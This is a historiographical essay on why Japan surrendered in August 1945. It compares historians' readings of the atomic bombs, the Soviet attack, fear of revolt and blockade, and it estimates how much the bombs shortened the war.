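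Togo met the emperor on 8 August in a new shelter that officials hoped would withstand an atomic bomb. Hasegawa puts the meeting in the morning and Frank puts it in the afternoon. By Togo's account, Hirohito said that a weapon like this left Japan less and less able to fight on, that Japan should not miss the chance to end the war "by bargaining for more favorable conditions now", and that Togo should arrange an early peace.

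Asada and Hasegawa disagree about whom Hirohito wanted to bargain with. In his English article, Asada inserted "with the Allied powers" in brackets after "bargaining", which makes the remark sound like a decision to deal with the United States. Hasegawa found no such insertion in Asada's Japanese version. He argues that Japan was then bargaining only with the Soviet Union, and that the emperor was therefore asking Togo to speed up the existing policy.

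Frank's reading has become firmer. In *Downfall* (1999) he wrote that the emperor still balked at simply accepting the Potsdam terms. In his 2026 essay he writes that Hirohito decided to surrender during this audience, and in *To Bear the Unbearable* that new evidence confirms Togo's account of how the bomb moved the emperor. Hasegawa cites a contrary witness, the emperor's aide-de-camp Shigeru Hasunuma, who later testified that the bomb did not seem to have affected Hirohito greatly, because the palace still knew too little about Hiroshima on 8 and 9 August. Asada gives far more weight to Togo and Kido. They were closer to the decision, though they also had more reason to embellish their accounts.

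Even if Togo's memory was perfect, the words he recorded connect the bomb with a wish to end the war soon but don't show whether Hirohito would have accepted the Allies' terms at that point.

### The attempt to call the council on 8 August

Hirohito told Togo to pass his wishes on to Prime Minister Suzuki, and Togo asked Suzuki to convene the Supreme War Council as soon as possible. The council did not meet that day, and the recorded reason is that some of its military members had prior commitments. Asada calls the delay "criminal". Hasegawa takes it as a sign of how little the bomb had shocked these men, but Frank writes that the army "fended off" Togo's request. If Frank is right, the delay shows that the army did not want to discuss surrender, but it is little evidence of how seriously the army took the bomb.

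A diary entry from 8 August confirms that the council already had a meeting planned for 9 August. In the entry, which Wilson summarizes, Rear Admiral Takagi recorded a conversation with Navy Minister Yonai. They discussed the council meeting, a coming ten percent cut in Tokyo's rice ration and the lack of good news from Moscow. They mentioned Hiroshima only in passing, as one reason conditions at home were getting worse. Yonai expected the council to discuss independence for "East India", and Wilson points out that Yonai did not mention the bomb as an agenda item. Perhaps the council had a routine meeting scheduled and Suzuki planned to use it to discuss ending the war.

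Sakomizu, who had to make the arrangements, published two accounts of that night. They differ on the order of events.

- **The 1964 memoir.** On the evening of 8 August Sakomizu gave Suzuki a report from the physicist Yoshio Nishina, who had confirmed that the bomb was atomic. Suzuki told him to call the council and the cabinet for the next day to discuss ending the war. Sakomizu finished at 2 a.m. and went to bed thinking about Sato's meeting with the Soviet foreign minister. At 3 a.m. a journalist telephoned with news of the Soviet declaration of war.
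- **The 1973 memoir.** Suzuki said that, now they knew the bomb was atomic, he would give the council his views on ending the war. Sakomizu was drafting Suzuki's statement when the journalist called at about 1 a.m.

The journalist, writing in 1947, put the call at 4 a.m. The 1964 memoir is therefore closer to an independent source than the 1973 one, which moves the news forward by three hours. Asada relied on the 1973 version to argue that Suzuki had already decided to surrender when the Soviets attacked. Hasegawa prefers the 1964 version, which suggests that Suzuki was still hoping for help from Moscow.

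In both memoirs, however, Suzuki already wanted the council to discuss ending the war before anyone in Tokyo knew about the Soviet attack. Neither makes clear what terms he had in mind.

Suzuki's own statements do not settle whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet attack led him to end the war. He told American interrogators in December 1945 that the council had planned for a decisive battle until the atomic bomb convinced it that the Americans would no longer need to land. Frank gives this statement great weight. Hasegawa objects that the Japanese word for "atomic bomb" can be singular or plural, so Suzuki may have meant both bombs, the second of which fell after the Soviet attack. A 1969 biography of Suzuki says that after Hiroshima he saw no alternative to ending the war, but that he took responsibility for ending it only when he heard about the invasion of Manchuria.

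### The Soviet attack, and Kawabe's two accounts

Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, handed Sato the declaration of war at 5 p.m. on 8 August, which was 11 p.m. in Tokyo. Sato tried to cable the news home, but the message never left Moscow. The government in Tokyo heard of the attack from a news agency at about 4 a.m. on 9 August. In their first reports, commanders in Manchuria counted three Soviet infantry divisions and two armored brigades, when the true figures were fifteen and eight, and they missed a second invasion from the west.

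According to Wilson, Hirohito sent for Kido as soon as he heard that the Soviet Union had entered the war. Hirohito said this made it all the more urgent to find a way to end the war, and told Kido to speak frankly with Suzuki. Wilson contrasts this with Hirohito's response to Hiroshima, when he only asked for more details. That contrast is too strong if Togo's account of 8 August is even roughly accurate.

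The best evidence of the army's reaction is the diary of General Torashiro Kawabe, its deputy chief of staff. On 7 August Kawabe wrote that the reports from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him and that Japan must fight on. He used the word *shigeki*, literally a "stimulus", rather than *shogeki*, "shock". On 9 August he began, "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that his judgment had been wrong. But he then wrote that Japan should not consider peace. That morning he sketched a plan to declare martial law, dismiss the cabinet and set up a military dictatorship.

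Asada quotes the lines about fighting on to show that the Soviet attack had not weakened the army's will. Hasegawa quotes the exclamation and the admission of error to show that the attack shocked Kawabe more than Hiroshima had. In a 2026 essay, Frank accepts that comparison but stresses that Kawabe then planned for a longer war under army rule. The entry supports all these observations, since Kawabe could be shocked by the attack and still refuse to surrender.

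In November 1949 an interrogator asked Kawabe whether Hiroshima or the Soviet entry into the war had done more to end it. Kawabe said Hiroshima had not shocked him more than it did because he had known that even the Americans could not make many such bombs, Tokyo had escaped atomic attack, and people were used to air raids. He called the Soviet entry "a great shock when it actually came", but said he could not give a definite answer because the two events had come so close together.

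The diary passages that Hasegawa quotes contain none of those reasons for staying calm about the bomb. Kawabe may have thought of them on 7 August or worked them out later, after learning how few bombs there had been. The interrogator had also invited him to rank two causes, which he had not tried to do in 1945. Even the diary should be read with some care, because the version printed with Kawabe's memoirs leaves out part of what he wrote on the evening of 9 August.

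The next entries show that the emperor's decision for peace changed Kawabe's mind. When he learned of it on 10 August, he wrote, "Alas, everything is over." He did not blame the chiefs of staff for failing to promise victory, and admitted that he could not have promised it either.

### The council of 9 August and the "hundred bombs"

The Supreme War Council met at about 10:30 on the morning of 9 August. Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms on one condition, that the imperial institution survive. Suzuki and Yonai supported him. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda wanted three more conditions: Japan would disarm its own forces, Japan would try its own war criminals, and the Allies would not occupy the country. The council could act only unanimously, so the three-to-three split left it unable to decide.

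News of Nagasaki arrived during the discussion. Frank calls the news devastating for anyone who had hoped the Americans had no arsenal of atomic bombs. Hasegawa thinks it made no difference, since neither side changed its position. He cites Japan's official military history, which found no other record that treated the second bomb's effect seriously.

At the cabinet meeting that afternoon, Army Minister Anami announced that the Americans had a hundred atomic bombs and could drop three a day, and that Tokyo might be next. Within three days, some military leaders had gone from doubting that the bomb was atomic to saying the United States had about a hundred times as many as it really did. Frank infers that Nagasaki had convinced Anami that the arsenal existed. But Anami kept all four of his conditions and did not change his vote.

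In a report for the Japanese parliament in September 1945, the army argued that atomic bombs would not have directly affected the defense of the homeland, because they would be very hard to use on a battlefield where the two armies were close together. A newspaper report of the same month, Papers Past's *Decision to End War*, attributes a similar argument to Anami. The argument was wrong about American intentions, since on 13 August Hull was considering that use of the bombs.

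Suzuki told Kido after the morning meeting that the council had settled on four conditions, and Kido at first accepted them. That afternoon Prince Konoye, the emperor's brother Prince Takamatsu and the former foreign minister Mamoru Shigemitsu persuaded Kido that the Allies would treat four conditions as a refusal. Kido then won over the emperor. Frank considers this arguably the most critical moment. According to Shigemitsu's 1952 memoir, he argued to Kido that further Soviet advances would endanger the imperial house.

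### The emperor's first intervention

The leaders gathered before the emperor around midnight. Umezu told him that the Soviet entry into the war was unfavorable but did not invalidate the plan to defend the homeland. When Baron Hiranuma asked what the army was doing about atomic bombs, Umezu replied that it was taking measures, and that air raids would never make it surrender. Anami hinted at civil war. Suzuki then asked the emperor to decide, and Hirohito backed surrender on a single condition.

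Hirohito's reasons matter more than anyone else's, but no verbatim record of them exists. Frank treats the notes of two men who were in the room, Admiral Zenshiro Hoshina and General Sumihisa Ikeda, as the nearest thing to minutes. By Frank's account, Hirohito said he had lost confidence in the plan to defend Japan and pointed to the unfinished beach defenses near Tokyo. He also mentioned the situation at home and the destruction from conventional and atomic bombing.

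Hasegawa disputes the speech's reference to the atomic bomb. He traces it to a single source, the log of Lieutenant Colonel Masahiko Takeshita, who was not at the conference and must have heard about it from his brother-in-law, Anami. Togo, Sakomizu, Toyoda and Hoshina were present, and none mentions the bomb in the accounts Hasegawa checked. In *Downfall*, Frank inserted the reference in brackets into another historian's version of the speech.

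This weakens the case for the bomb's influence but doesn't defeat it. Takeshita's log is secondhand but apparently dates from the time, while several of the accounts that omit the bomb are much later. It would also be odd if Hirohito had talked about air raids that night without thinking of Hiroshima. Still, the remark is too uncertain to treat as a firm quotation.

### The conditional offer and the American reply

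Japan's message of 10 August accepted the Potsdam terms on the understanding that they did not prejudice "the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". Togo had brought a narrower condition to the conference, and Hiranuma had persuaded the others to widen it. Frank reads the final wording as a demand for a veto over the occupation's reforms, and Hasegawa agrees. In a review of Hasegawa's book for ISSF, an online forum for historians, Frank credits Hasegawa with showing that Hirohito wanted more on 9 August than Togo would have settled for. The emperor's first decision therefore led to an offer that the Allies were likely to refuse.

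The Byrnes note put the emperor under an Allied supreme commander and left Japan's form of government to the "freely expressed will" of its people. It neither promised to keep the throne nor threatened to abolish it. Umezu and Toyoda told the emperor, according to Burr, that accepting the note would make Japan virtually a "slave nation". Hirohito rebuked them for jumping to conclusions. In the cabinet on 13 August, Anami argued that Japan still had some power to fight. Suzuki found in the note a "dim hope in the dark" that the emperor would survive.

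According to a popular history, Suzuki also told Anami that day that Japan must settle while it could still deal with the United States, or the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea. If he said it, this is among the clearest statements by any leader that fear of the Soviets was driving the timing. Hasegawa takes the remark from a Japanese edition of Kazutoshi Hando's *Japan's Longest Day* (1968). He acknowledges that the book gives no source for it, but thinks the book's sources were generally reliable. Frank would have good grounds for objecting to the remark as evidence, much as Hasegawa objects to Takeshita's log.

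### The second intervention and the coup

On the morning of 14 August, American planes dropped leaflets over Japan that revealed the secret negotiations. Kido went to the emperor within minutes of seeing one, and Suzuki soon joined them. They moved that day's conference from the early afternoon to about 11 a.m. Hirohito heard the objections of Umezu, Toyoda and Anami, then asked everyone to accept the Byrnes note, saying that more war would reduce the nation to ashes. Hiroshi Shimomura, the government's director of information, published this account in 1948, and Burr thinks he wanted to shift blame onto the army. Hirohito also spoke to senior officers that day and mentioned both the Soviet entry into the war and the enemy's "scientific power".

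Hirohito recorded a surrender announcement for the radio. That night rebel officers seized the palace to find the recording. *Hirohito surrender broadcast*, an encyclopedia article, puts the force at up to 1,000 men. The rebels got lost in the building and missed the two discs, which officials had hidden in a pile of documents. Palace staff later smuggled the discs out, one in a lacquer box and the other in a lunch bag. A rebel major, Kenji Hatanaka, went to the radio station to prevent the broadcast, but the army command for eastern Japan ordered him to stop.

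The plotters were mostly middle-ranking officers, and they knew they needed Anami. He seemed to waver, then refused to join them and killed himself. Frank thinks the plot had no real chance without him. If so, the outcome depended on one man who had opposed the surrender until that day.

Frank sees a greater danger outside Japan. The commanders in China and Southeast Asia, who led between a quarter and a third of all Japanese troops, told Tokyo they would not comply. The emperor had to send personal representatives to secure their obedience, and several days passed before the government could be sure that its forces would obey. Yonai later told interrogators that those days were his most anxious.

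### The rescripts of 15 and 17 August

Hirohito's announcement went out at noon on 15 August. Its text, an imperial rescript (a formal proclamation), is dated the previous day. In the translation in "The World and Japan" Database's *Imperial Rescript, August 14, 1945* (1945), Hirohito opens with "the general trends of the world" and conditions within the empire, then blames the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb". He does not mention the Soviet attack. He also warns against outbursts of emotion. Japan Society's *Emperor's surrender statement* attributes this warning to the government's fear of extremists in the army.

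A second rescript, addressed to soldiers and sailors on 17 August, instead gives the Soviet entry as a reason for making peace and does not mention the bomb. Frank uses the broadcast as evidence that the bomb mattered most to the emperor, and Hasegawa cites the later rescript in reply. Frank argues that the two texts differ because they had different audiences. Commanders overseas, he says, knew little about atomic weapons and had little reason to fear them, but they understood the threat of a Soviet army.

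That explanation is persuasive, and it weakens both rescripts as evidence of what moved Hirohito. If officials chose the reason that would persuade soldiers, they could equally have chosen the one that would persuade civilians. The drafting history supports this. Sakomizu wrote the broadcast text and gave the military one to a subordinate in the same office, who had probably finished it by 15 August, so the two men wrote their different explanations at almost the same time. Sakomizu later said that the aim was to blame the defeat on the bomb rather than the military, and called this "a clever pretext". Two other government statements from 15 August, one by the cabinet and one by Suzuki, gave both reasons.

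Private remarks are more useful, though they aren't conclusive either. On 12 August Yonai told Takagi that the bombs and the Soviet entry were "gifts from the gods", because the government could now stop the war without admitting its fear of unrest at home. A few weeks later, Hirohito wrote to his son that Japan had underestimated the British and Americans and had neglected science. Frank notes that Hirohito never mentioned the Soviet Union in the letter. But Hirohito was explaining why Japan lost the war, not why it surrendered in mid-August.

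### How long each step took

Wilson and Hasegawa both compare the two shocks by how soon the council met after each. The council met about 74 hours after the bomb exploded at 8:15 a.m. on 6 August, and about six hours after news of the Soviet attack. Wilson adds that in 1962 President Kennedy had a new committee in session within three hours of learning about Soviet missiles in Cuba. The main steps, measured from the times given above, were as follows.

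| Step | Tokyo time | Hours after Hiroshima | Hours after news of the Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet discusses Hiroshima | Afternoon, 7 August | About 30 | – |
| Supreme War Council meets | 10:30 a.m., 9 August | 74 | 6 to 6.5 |
| First conference with the emperor | About midnight, 9–10 August | 88 | 20 |
| Second conference with the emperor | 10:50 a.m., 14 August | 195 | 127 |
| Radio announcement | Noon, 15 August | 220 | 152 |

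The comparison of 74 hours with six is flawed. On 8 August Togo asked for a meeting, and both Takagi's diary and Sakomizu's memoirs show that one was already planned for 9 August before anybody in Tokyo knew about the Soviet attack. The council might have met at about the same hour without the attack. Hasegawa replies that the formal rules required a new summons, so the meeting that took place was not the one Sakomizu had arranged, though he grants that Sakomizu's preparations made it easier to call. The attack certainly changed what the council had to discuss, because it ended any hope of mediation, but the six-hour gap cannot show how urgent the attack seemed.

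Judging the response to Hiroshima by the council also makes it look slower than it was. The cabinet discussed the bomb after about 30 hours, though it decided only to protest and investigate. Officials also needed physicists to identify the bomb, whereas they could recognize an invasion without such help.

Recognizing the bomb as atomic took between one day and two and a half, depending on who had to be convinced. Most of the cabinet thought on 7 August that it was probably atomic, but Nishina's confirmation did not reach Suzuki until the evening of 8 August. The council met at most a day after Togo's request, and that delay overlapped with the wait for Nishina's confirmation.

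Agreement took far longer. About 120 of the 195 hours between the bombing of Hiroshima and the emperor's final decision came after the council first met. At that meeting, its members already knew about the Soviet attack and were about to hear of the bombing of Nagasaki. The government spent part of the remaining time waiting for Washington's answer to its conditional offer, and most of the rest on a disagreement about terms that neither the cabinet nor the council could resolve under its own rules.

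## Which cause mattered most, and what would have happened without it

Japan's leaders decided to surrender while several disasters were unfolding at once, and the surviving records don't show which mattered most. Historians have proposed at least five explanations, which conflict less than they seem to because they partly explain different things. Frank points out that to end the war, someone with authority had to decide to surrender, and then the armed forces had to obey. The event that did most to bring about the decision may not be the one that secured obedience.

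### The Hiroshima bomb

The case that Hiroshima mattered most rests largely on the argument that the bomb made Ketsu-Go, Japan's plan for the rest of the war, unworkable. On this view the bomb worked by denial as well as by punishment. Japan's army could inflict heavy losses only on troops who landed. If the United States could now destroy Japan with a few aircraft, it had no need to land anyone, and Japan's military leaders had, in Frank's words, "nothing to offer but national suicide". Prime Minister Suzuki gave American interrogators much the same reasoning in December 1945.

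Asada puts more weight on shock. In Hasegawa's summary, Asada argues that the Soviet invasion of Manchuria was only an indirect blow, whereas the bomb struck the homeland by surprise and threatened the whole Japanese people with extinction. Frank ranks the atomic bombs first in *Ending the Pacific War*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay for history teachers. He argues that the bombs moved the emperor to act, and that the surrender would never have begun without him. He gives the Soviet attack a large part in the second step, which was getting the armies overseas to obey.

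Hasegawa objects that the government's policy did not change in the three days between Hiroshima and the Soviet attack. Togo kept pressing Moscow for an answer, and the Supreme War Council did not meet. The army also disagreed with Suzuki about what the bomb meant. It kept preparing for an invasion, and rightly, because American planners never replaced the invasion with atomic bombing alone. American officials did not expect quick results either. Wilson notes that army intelligence predicted on 12 August that the bomb would have no decisive effect for 30 days, and that Secretary of War Stimson was about to go on vacation when Japan's first offer arrived.

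The council's delay is weak evidence, because officials were still identifying the bomb and a meeting was already planned. But the objection is right that, as far as the records show, the bomb had not yet led anyone in authority to accept the Allied terms.

### The Soviet attack

Wilson argues that the Soviet attack mattered most because it ended both of Japan's plans for getting better terms, Soviet mediation and a decisive battle, which could still have worked after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union could not mediate in a war it had joined on 9 August, and the Japanese army had moved its strength south to meet the Americans. Only two divisions and a brigade defended the northern island of Hokkaido, and they had dug in on the east side, while Soviet plans called for landing 100,000 men from the west. Hasegawa adds that the defenders had prepared nothing at Rumoi, where the Soviet forces intended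 to land.

Asada replies that the army had expected a Soviet attack, so it can't have been much of a shock. Hasegawa has strong evidence that the army didn't expect one so soon. In early July the General Staff judged that a large Soviet offensive was likely only after February 1946, though it called for vigilance in August and September. At the end of July Colonel Suenari Shiraki warned that the attack might come as early as 10 August. Colonel Suetaka Tanemura, who wanted to keep the Soviets neutral, answered that Stalin was "not so stupid as to attack Japan hastily". Tanemura's view prevailed. On 8 August staff officers were still planning how to respond if Moscow demanded that Japan leave the Asian mainland. They preferred to agree, hoping to keep the Soviets neutral or even bring them into the war on Japan's side.

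Hasegawa also proposes a political motive. Once the Soviets were enemies, surrendering to the Americans looked like the best chance of saving the imperial house, and the sooner Japan surrendered, the less say the Soviets would have. Suzuki's reported warning that the Soviets would take Hokkaido fits this motive, if he really gave it.

Frank replies that commanders such as Umezu and Kawabe did not behave as though their plan had collapsed. He also finds only two explicit references to the Soviet attack in the emperor's statements from the time. Hasegawa grants that the effect of the attack on the emperor is "difficult to document". He argues that Japan's leaders avoided the subject out of shame, because it exposed their mistake in trusting Moscow. That may be true, but it makes his argument hard to test, because leaders' remarks about the Soviets and their silence would both count as evidence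 for it.

Nobody disputes that the Soviet attack ended Japan's hope of Soviet mediation, so this is the stronger part of the Soviet explanation. Whether the attack also ended the hope of a decisive battle depends on how much one believes the generals who said they could still fight one.

### The second bomb

Scott argued in August 2026 that Nagasaki, not Hiroshima, ended the war. On his account, many Japanese leaders regarded Hiroshima as a terrible but isolated event, since a weapon so new and expensive could exist only in tiny numbers. After the second explosion, 75 hours later, Tokyo could not know whether the Americans had two bombs or twenty, and had to consider that they might destroy one city after another without ever invading. The argument makes sense if a political result depends on having a stock of weapons as well as a working device, because the second bomb was evidence of a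 stock when the first had already proved that the device worked.

Hasegawa finds no sign that the news had this effect on the council, which remained split as before. He concludes that the decision would have been the same without Nagasaki. Even Asada, who thinks the atomic bombs mattered more than the Soviet attack, calls the second bomb unnecessary, though he thinks it probably had "confirmatory effects". Scott's article also leaves out the Soviet attack, which Tokyo had learned of only hours before, so everything that changed on 9 August appears to be the result of Nagasaki.

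A more modest version of Scott's claim may still be right. The emperor made the decision, so the council's unchanged votes don't rule out an effect on him or his advisers. On 13 August Suzuki told the cabinet that atomic bombs had nullified the traditional defense of the homeland, a claim that would have been harder to maintain after a single explosion. But Kido and the emperor were persuaded to drop three of the four conditions on the afternoon of 9 August, by an argument that was apparently about how the Allies would respond, not how many bombs they had.

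### Fear of revolt

When Navy Minister Yonai called the bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from the gods, he added that he had long wanted peace mainly because of conditions inside Japan. Frank also lists warnings about unrest from Konoye, Kido, Togo, Anami, Hiranuma, Suzuki, Umezu and Kawabe between February and mid-August. The emperor mentioned the domestic situation when he first backed surrender and again in both rescripts. On 13, 14 and 15 August Kido met the head of the Tokyo police to hear about possible disorder.

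Japan's leaders feared that a hungry and bombed population would turn against the throne, perhaps under communist leadership. The average diet had fallen from about 2,000 calories a day in 1941 to 1,640 in 1945, and the blockade had reduced food imports to almost nothing.

Leaders' fear of a revolt may have been mistaken. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) found little popular pressure for surrender, and the public accepted the emperor's announcement without the resistance that some leaders had feared. The fear could still have influenced the government, but it had been growing since at least February, so it explains why leaders wanted to end the war better than it explains why they did so in the second week of August. The historian Jeremy Yellen, who studied this fear at length, concluded that it was one factor among several, according to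 Bernstein's *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* (2023).

### Several pressures together

The British historian Richard Overy argued in *Rain of Ruin* (2025) that several pressures together caused the surrender. Frank's view is closer to Overy's than his ranking of the bombs suggests, since he attributes the emperor's decision to lost faith in Ketsu-Go, conventional as well as atomic bombing, and fear of revolt. The Strategic Bombing Survey saw little point in attributing the surrender to any one of its many causes.

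This is probably the safest answer, but it leaves out how much each cause contributed. Removing any one pressure would have kept Japan fighting if all of them were necessary, but would have made little difference if some were sufficient by themselves. Blockade and hunger had weakened the government's position over many months, whereas the bombs and the Soviet attack came within four days. We can't learn from a list of causes how long the slow pressures would have taken to bring about surrender without the sudden ones.

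### The bomb as an excuse

After the war many Japanese officials said that the atomic bomb had forced them to surrender. Wilson thinks these statements are unreliable because the bomb let the speakers save face. Kido said that military leaders would be spared some of the humiliation if they could believe that science had beaten them, and not a lack of spirit or their own strategic errors. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes another account that called the bomb "a good excuse" because nobody then had to blame the military, the manufacturers or anyone else. Some officials also faced war crimes trials and had reason to say what their American captors wanted to hear.

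Americans had their own reasons to accept that the bomb had ended the war. Wilson observes that if the Soviet attack had ended it, Moscow could have claimed to have done in four days what the United States had failed to do in four years. Hasegawa therefore gives extra weight to Kawabe and Toyoda, who stressed the Soviet attack to American interrogators and gained nothing obvious by doing so.

The face-saving argument weakens the testimony for the bomb's importance, but it doesn't show that the bomb was unimportant, because an excuse can change what a government does. Kido said that the bomb had "assisted" the peace party but had not driven it to end the war. Bernstein points out that Yonai's remark can be read the same way, and that Asada used similar evidence to argue that the bomb justified a surrender that might not otherwise have come when it did.

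If that is right, part of the bomb's effect came from its novelty rather than the damage it did. It gave people who already wanted peace an excuse they could offer to people who didn't. A government that still expected to win would have had no use for such an excuse. The Soviet invasion provided another one. When Konoye heard about it, he said it might be a gift from the gods for controlling the army.

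### How the bomb and the Soviet attack are entangled

Separating the two shocks is harder still because the bomb influenced what the Soviets did. In an interview published as Hasegawa and Yamaguchi's *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2023), Hasegawa explains that Stalin had begun serious preparations for the attack in October 1944 and had settled on August, when his forces would be ready and the weather favorable. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, President Roosevelt had promised him southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and rights in Manchuria's ports and railways. Stalin did not think diplomacy alone would deliver them, and he believed his army had to take the territory before Japan surrendered.

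Hiroshima gave Stalin a reason to hurry. Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* argues that he responded by bringing the Soviet attack forward by about two days. If so, the bomb deserves some of the credit for whatever the attack achieved, but not much, since the attack was coming within days anyway.

A more important connection may go back to July. American staff officers drafting the Potsdam Declaration thought it would work best if the Allies issued it just as the Soviet Union entered the war. Stalin wanted to sign it, partly because an Allied invitation would help him justify breaking the neutrality pact with Japan. But after the successful test in New Mexico, Hasegawa argues, Truman hoped to end the war before the Soviets joined it. Byrnes gave the Soviet delegation the text only hours before its official release. The Soviets quickly wrote their own version and asked for a delay, but Byrnes told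 them it was too late.

If Stalin had signed the Potsdam Declaration, Japan would have lost hope of Soviet mediation on 26 July, two weeks earlier than it did. Hasegawa thinks that Stalin's signature, together with a promise that Japan could keep its monarchy, might have ended the war sooner, possibly before Hiroshima. He therefore takes seriously the claim that the bomb delayed the surrender by encouraging Truman to issue the declaration without either.

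This is the most speculative of the counterfactuals. Hasegawa admits that the army would surely have insisted on its other conditions. Frank adds that even after the war, neither the emperor, Kido, nor any member of the Supreme War Council claimed that any set of terms would have brought surrender before Hiroshima. The one piece of evidence on the other side is Konoye's statement to the Strategic Bombing Survey that on 12 July the emperor had secretly instructed him to accept any terms he could get in Moscow. But that too is postwar testimony, and the Soviets never let him come.

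### The Survey's forecast and its critics

A counterfactual date is when Japan would probably have surrendered had one cause been absent. To estimate it for the atomic bombs, one imagines the war without them but with everything else unchanged, including the blockade, the firebombing and the Soviet attack. The bombs' effect on the length of the war is the time from 14 August, the day Japan accepted the Allied terms, to that date.

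The Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Japan would have surrendered "certainly prior to 31 December 1945", and in all probability before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade. It found that the bombs had changed no votes in the Supreme War Council, but that they "did foreshorten the war" by helping Suzuki to bring the emperor into the decision.

Barton Bernstein attacked this forecast in 1995. Hasegawa, who agrees with him, reports his central complaint, that the Survey's own evidence does not support its conclusion. Bernstein called it "an unreliable guide" to when the war would have ended. There are several reasons for doubt:

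- **Missing witnesses.** The investigators questioned more than 700 Japanese officials but could not question Togo, who was awaiting trial, and did not interview the emperor.
- **The events of 9 August.** The Survey concluded that the Soviet attack did not materially hasten the surrender. Yet in its own chronology Suzuki and the emperor decided to accept the Potsdam terms within hours of hearing about the attack.
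- **An interest in the answer.** The War Department had created the Survey to assess air power, and the Survey found that air supremacy was the main factor in the timing of the surrender.

The forecast also assumed that American bombing would soon become much heavier, as Air & Space Forces Magazine explains. By Frank's figures, the B-29 fleet was due to grow from about 1,000 in August to more than 1,600 by early 1946.

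Bernstein thought that with the Soviet attack, heavy conventional bombing and the blockade, a surrender before November without the atomic bomb was "far more likely than not". In his 2023 essay, he argued more cautiously that new surrender terms together with the Soviet attack "might well" have produced the same result.

Hasegawa thinks that without the bombs, the Soviet attack would still have ended the war soon afterward, "almost certainly before November 1". Asada thought it might not have, though he agreed that the attack meant "the strategic bankruptcy of Japan". Even after the attack, the council could not agree, and the emperor had to intervene twice. Hasegawa's date depends on the emperor doing the same without Hiroshima, and no document can establish that he would have.

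### Atomic bombs without a Soviet attack

Hasegawa thinks the two bombs alone would probably not have brought surrender, because Japan would have kept waiting for Moscow to mediate. The United States could have kept dropping bombs as it produced them, but he doesn't claim to know how many it would have taken. He also wonders whether repeated atomic attacks would have strengthened Japanese resistance, or made a Soviet occupation seem preferable to an American one.

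Two earlier witness statements contradict him. Kido said that the government could have ended the war with the atomic bomb alone, and Sakomizu was sure that it could have done so without the Soviet declaration of war. Hasegawa distrusts both statements, and in 1967 Kido described the bombs and the Soviet attack as equally crucial. In any case, this counterfactual measures the contribution of the Soviet attack, not how much time the bombs saved.

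### Blockade, famine and the doubtful invasion

Most of these estimates use 1 November as a dividing line because the Americans planned to land on Kyushu that day. Frank doubts they would have gone ahead. The planners had expected to face eight to ten Japanese divisions and no more than 3,000 aircraft. By August, intercepted messages had revealed fourteen divisions, and Japan had about 10,700 aircraft. General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the attackers might have no numerical advantage.

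On 7 August General Marshall asked MacArthur whether the landing still made sense. MacArthur replied that the reports were exaggerated and that nobody should think of changing the plan. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, then asked for the opinion of Admiral Chester Nimitz, the senior naval commander in the Pacific. King already knew the answer, because in May Nimitz had privately withdrawn his support for an invasion. Frank has written elsewhere that the landing was not going ahead as planned. Bernstein stresses that, although some people in Washington considered a different landing site, nobody changed the plan before Japan surrendered.

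Without an invasion, the war could have run past 1 November with no great battle to end it. The United States would have relied on bombing and blockade, and on 11 August it ordered its bombers to make railways and other transport their first priority. This made the blockade far more dangerous to civilians, because coastal shipping had almost stopped and trains were the only remaining way to move food in bulk. About half the population lived in western and central Honshu, which could not feed itself. According to an American analysis that Frank cites, bombers and carrier planes could have broken the rail system in roughly two days of operations.

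Frank does not give a date by which hunger would have forced a surrender, and one is difficult to estimate. Japan's army vice-minister told a special session of parliament that the country had enough food to fight for one more year at most, which suggests a limit of about mid-1946. Attacks on the railways could have brought on the crisis much sooner. But a government can let its people starve for some time before it surrenders, and Japan's had approved Ketsu-Go in June despite having staff papers that forecast a catastrophic food shortage.

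Economic collapse would not have disarmed Japan by November either. The economist Edward Fuller argued in 2023 that a lack of oil had already paralyzed its forces. Bernstein's reply draws on another Strategic Bombing Survey report, which estimated that 10,000 suicide flights would need at most 50,000 barrels of aviation fuel. From its figures he calculates that Japan would have had about 600,000 barrels on 1 November, though much of it was scattered in caves and might not have reached the airfields. He argues more broadly that shortages lead to surrender only if leaders recognize them and decide that they outweigh the drawbacks of giving in.

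### The subtraction

The table sets out the estimates. There are 79 days between 14 August and 1 November, and 139 between 14 August and 31 December.

| Estimate | Causes taken away | Date of surrender | Time after 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States Strategic Bombing Survey, probable | Atomic bombs, Soviet attack, planned invasion | Before 1 November | Under 79 days |
| United States Strategic Bombing Survey, "certain" | The same | Before 31 December | Under 139 days |
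| Bernstein, writing in 1995 | Atomic bombs | Probably before November | Probably under 79 days |
| Hasegawa | Atomic bombs | Soon after the Soviet attack, almost certainly before 1 November | Perhaps weeks, under 79 days |
| Asada | Atomic bombs | Possibly after 1 November | Possibly more than 79 days |
| Food limit, from Frank | Atomic bombs | No forecast, but food might last until mid-1946 | Up to about ten months |
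| Hasegawa | Soviet attack | No date, since Japan would probably have fought on | Measures the Soviet attack, not the bombs |

The Survey's two rows give upper limits on the bomb's effect. If Japan would have surrendered by a certain date with neither the bombs nor the Soviet attack, it would presumably have surrendered no later with the Soviet attack alone.

The subtraction can understate the importance of two causes when either would have been enough alone. Suppose, for illustration, that Japan would have surrendered on 1 September with either shock alone, and on 1 December with neither. Removing only the bombs or only the Soviet attack delays the surrender by 18 days, while removing both delays it by 109 days. Most of the 109 days can't be attributed to either cause separately, because each could have replaced the other. If removing the bombs caused only a short delay, that would not prove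 they were a weak cause, only that another strong cause would have brought surrender soon afterwards.

Even on the assumptions most favorable to the bomb, it brought the surrender forward by several months, perhaps as many as ten. On Hasegawa's assumptions, it may have brought it forward by only weeks. None of these historians thinks Japan would have avoided defeat without the bomb. By 1945, as Bernstein puts it, American leaders no longer questioned that they would win and were asking how soon, on what terms and whether they could avoid a costly invasion.

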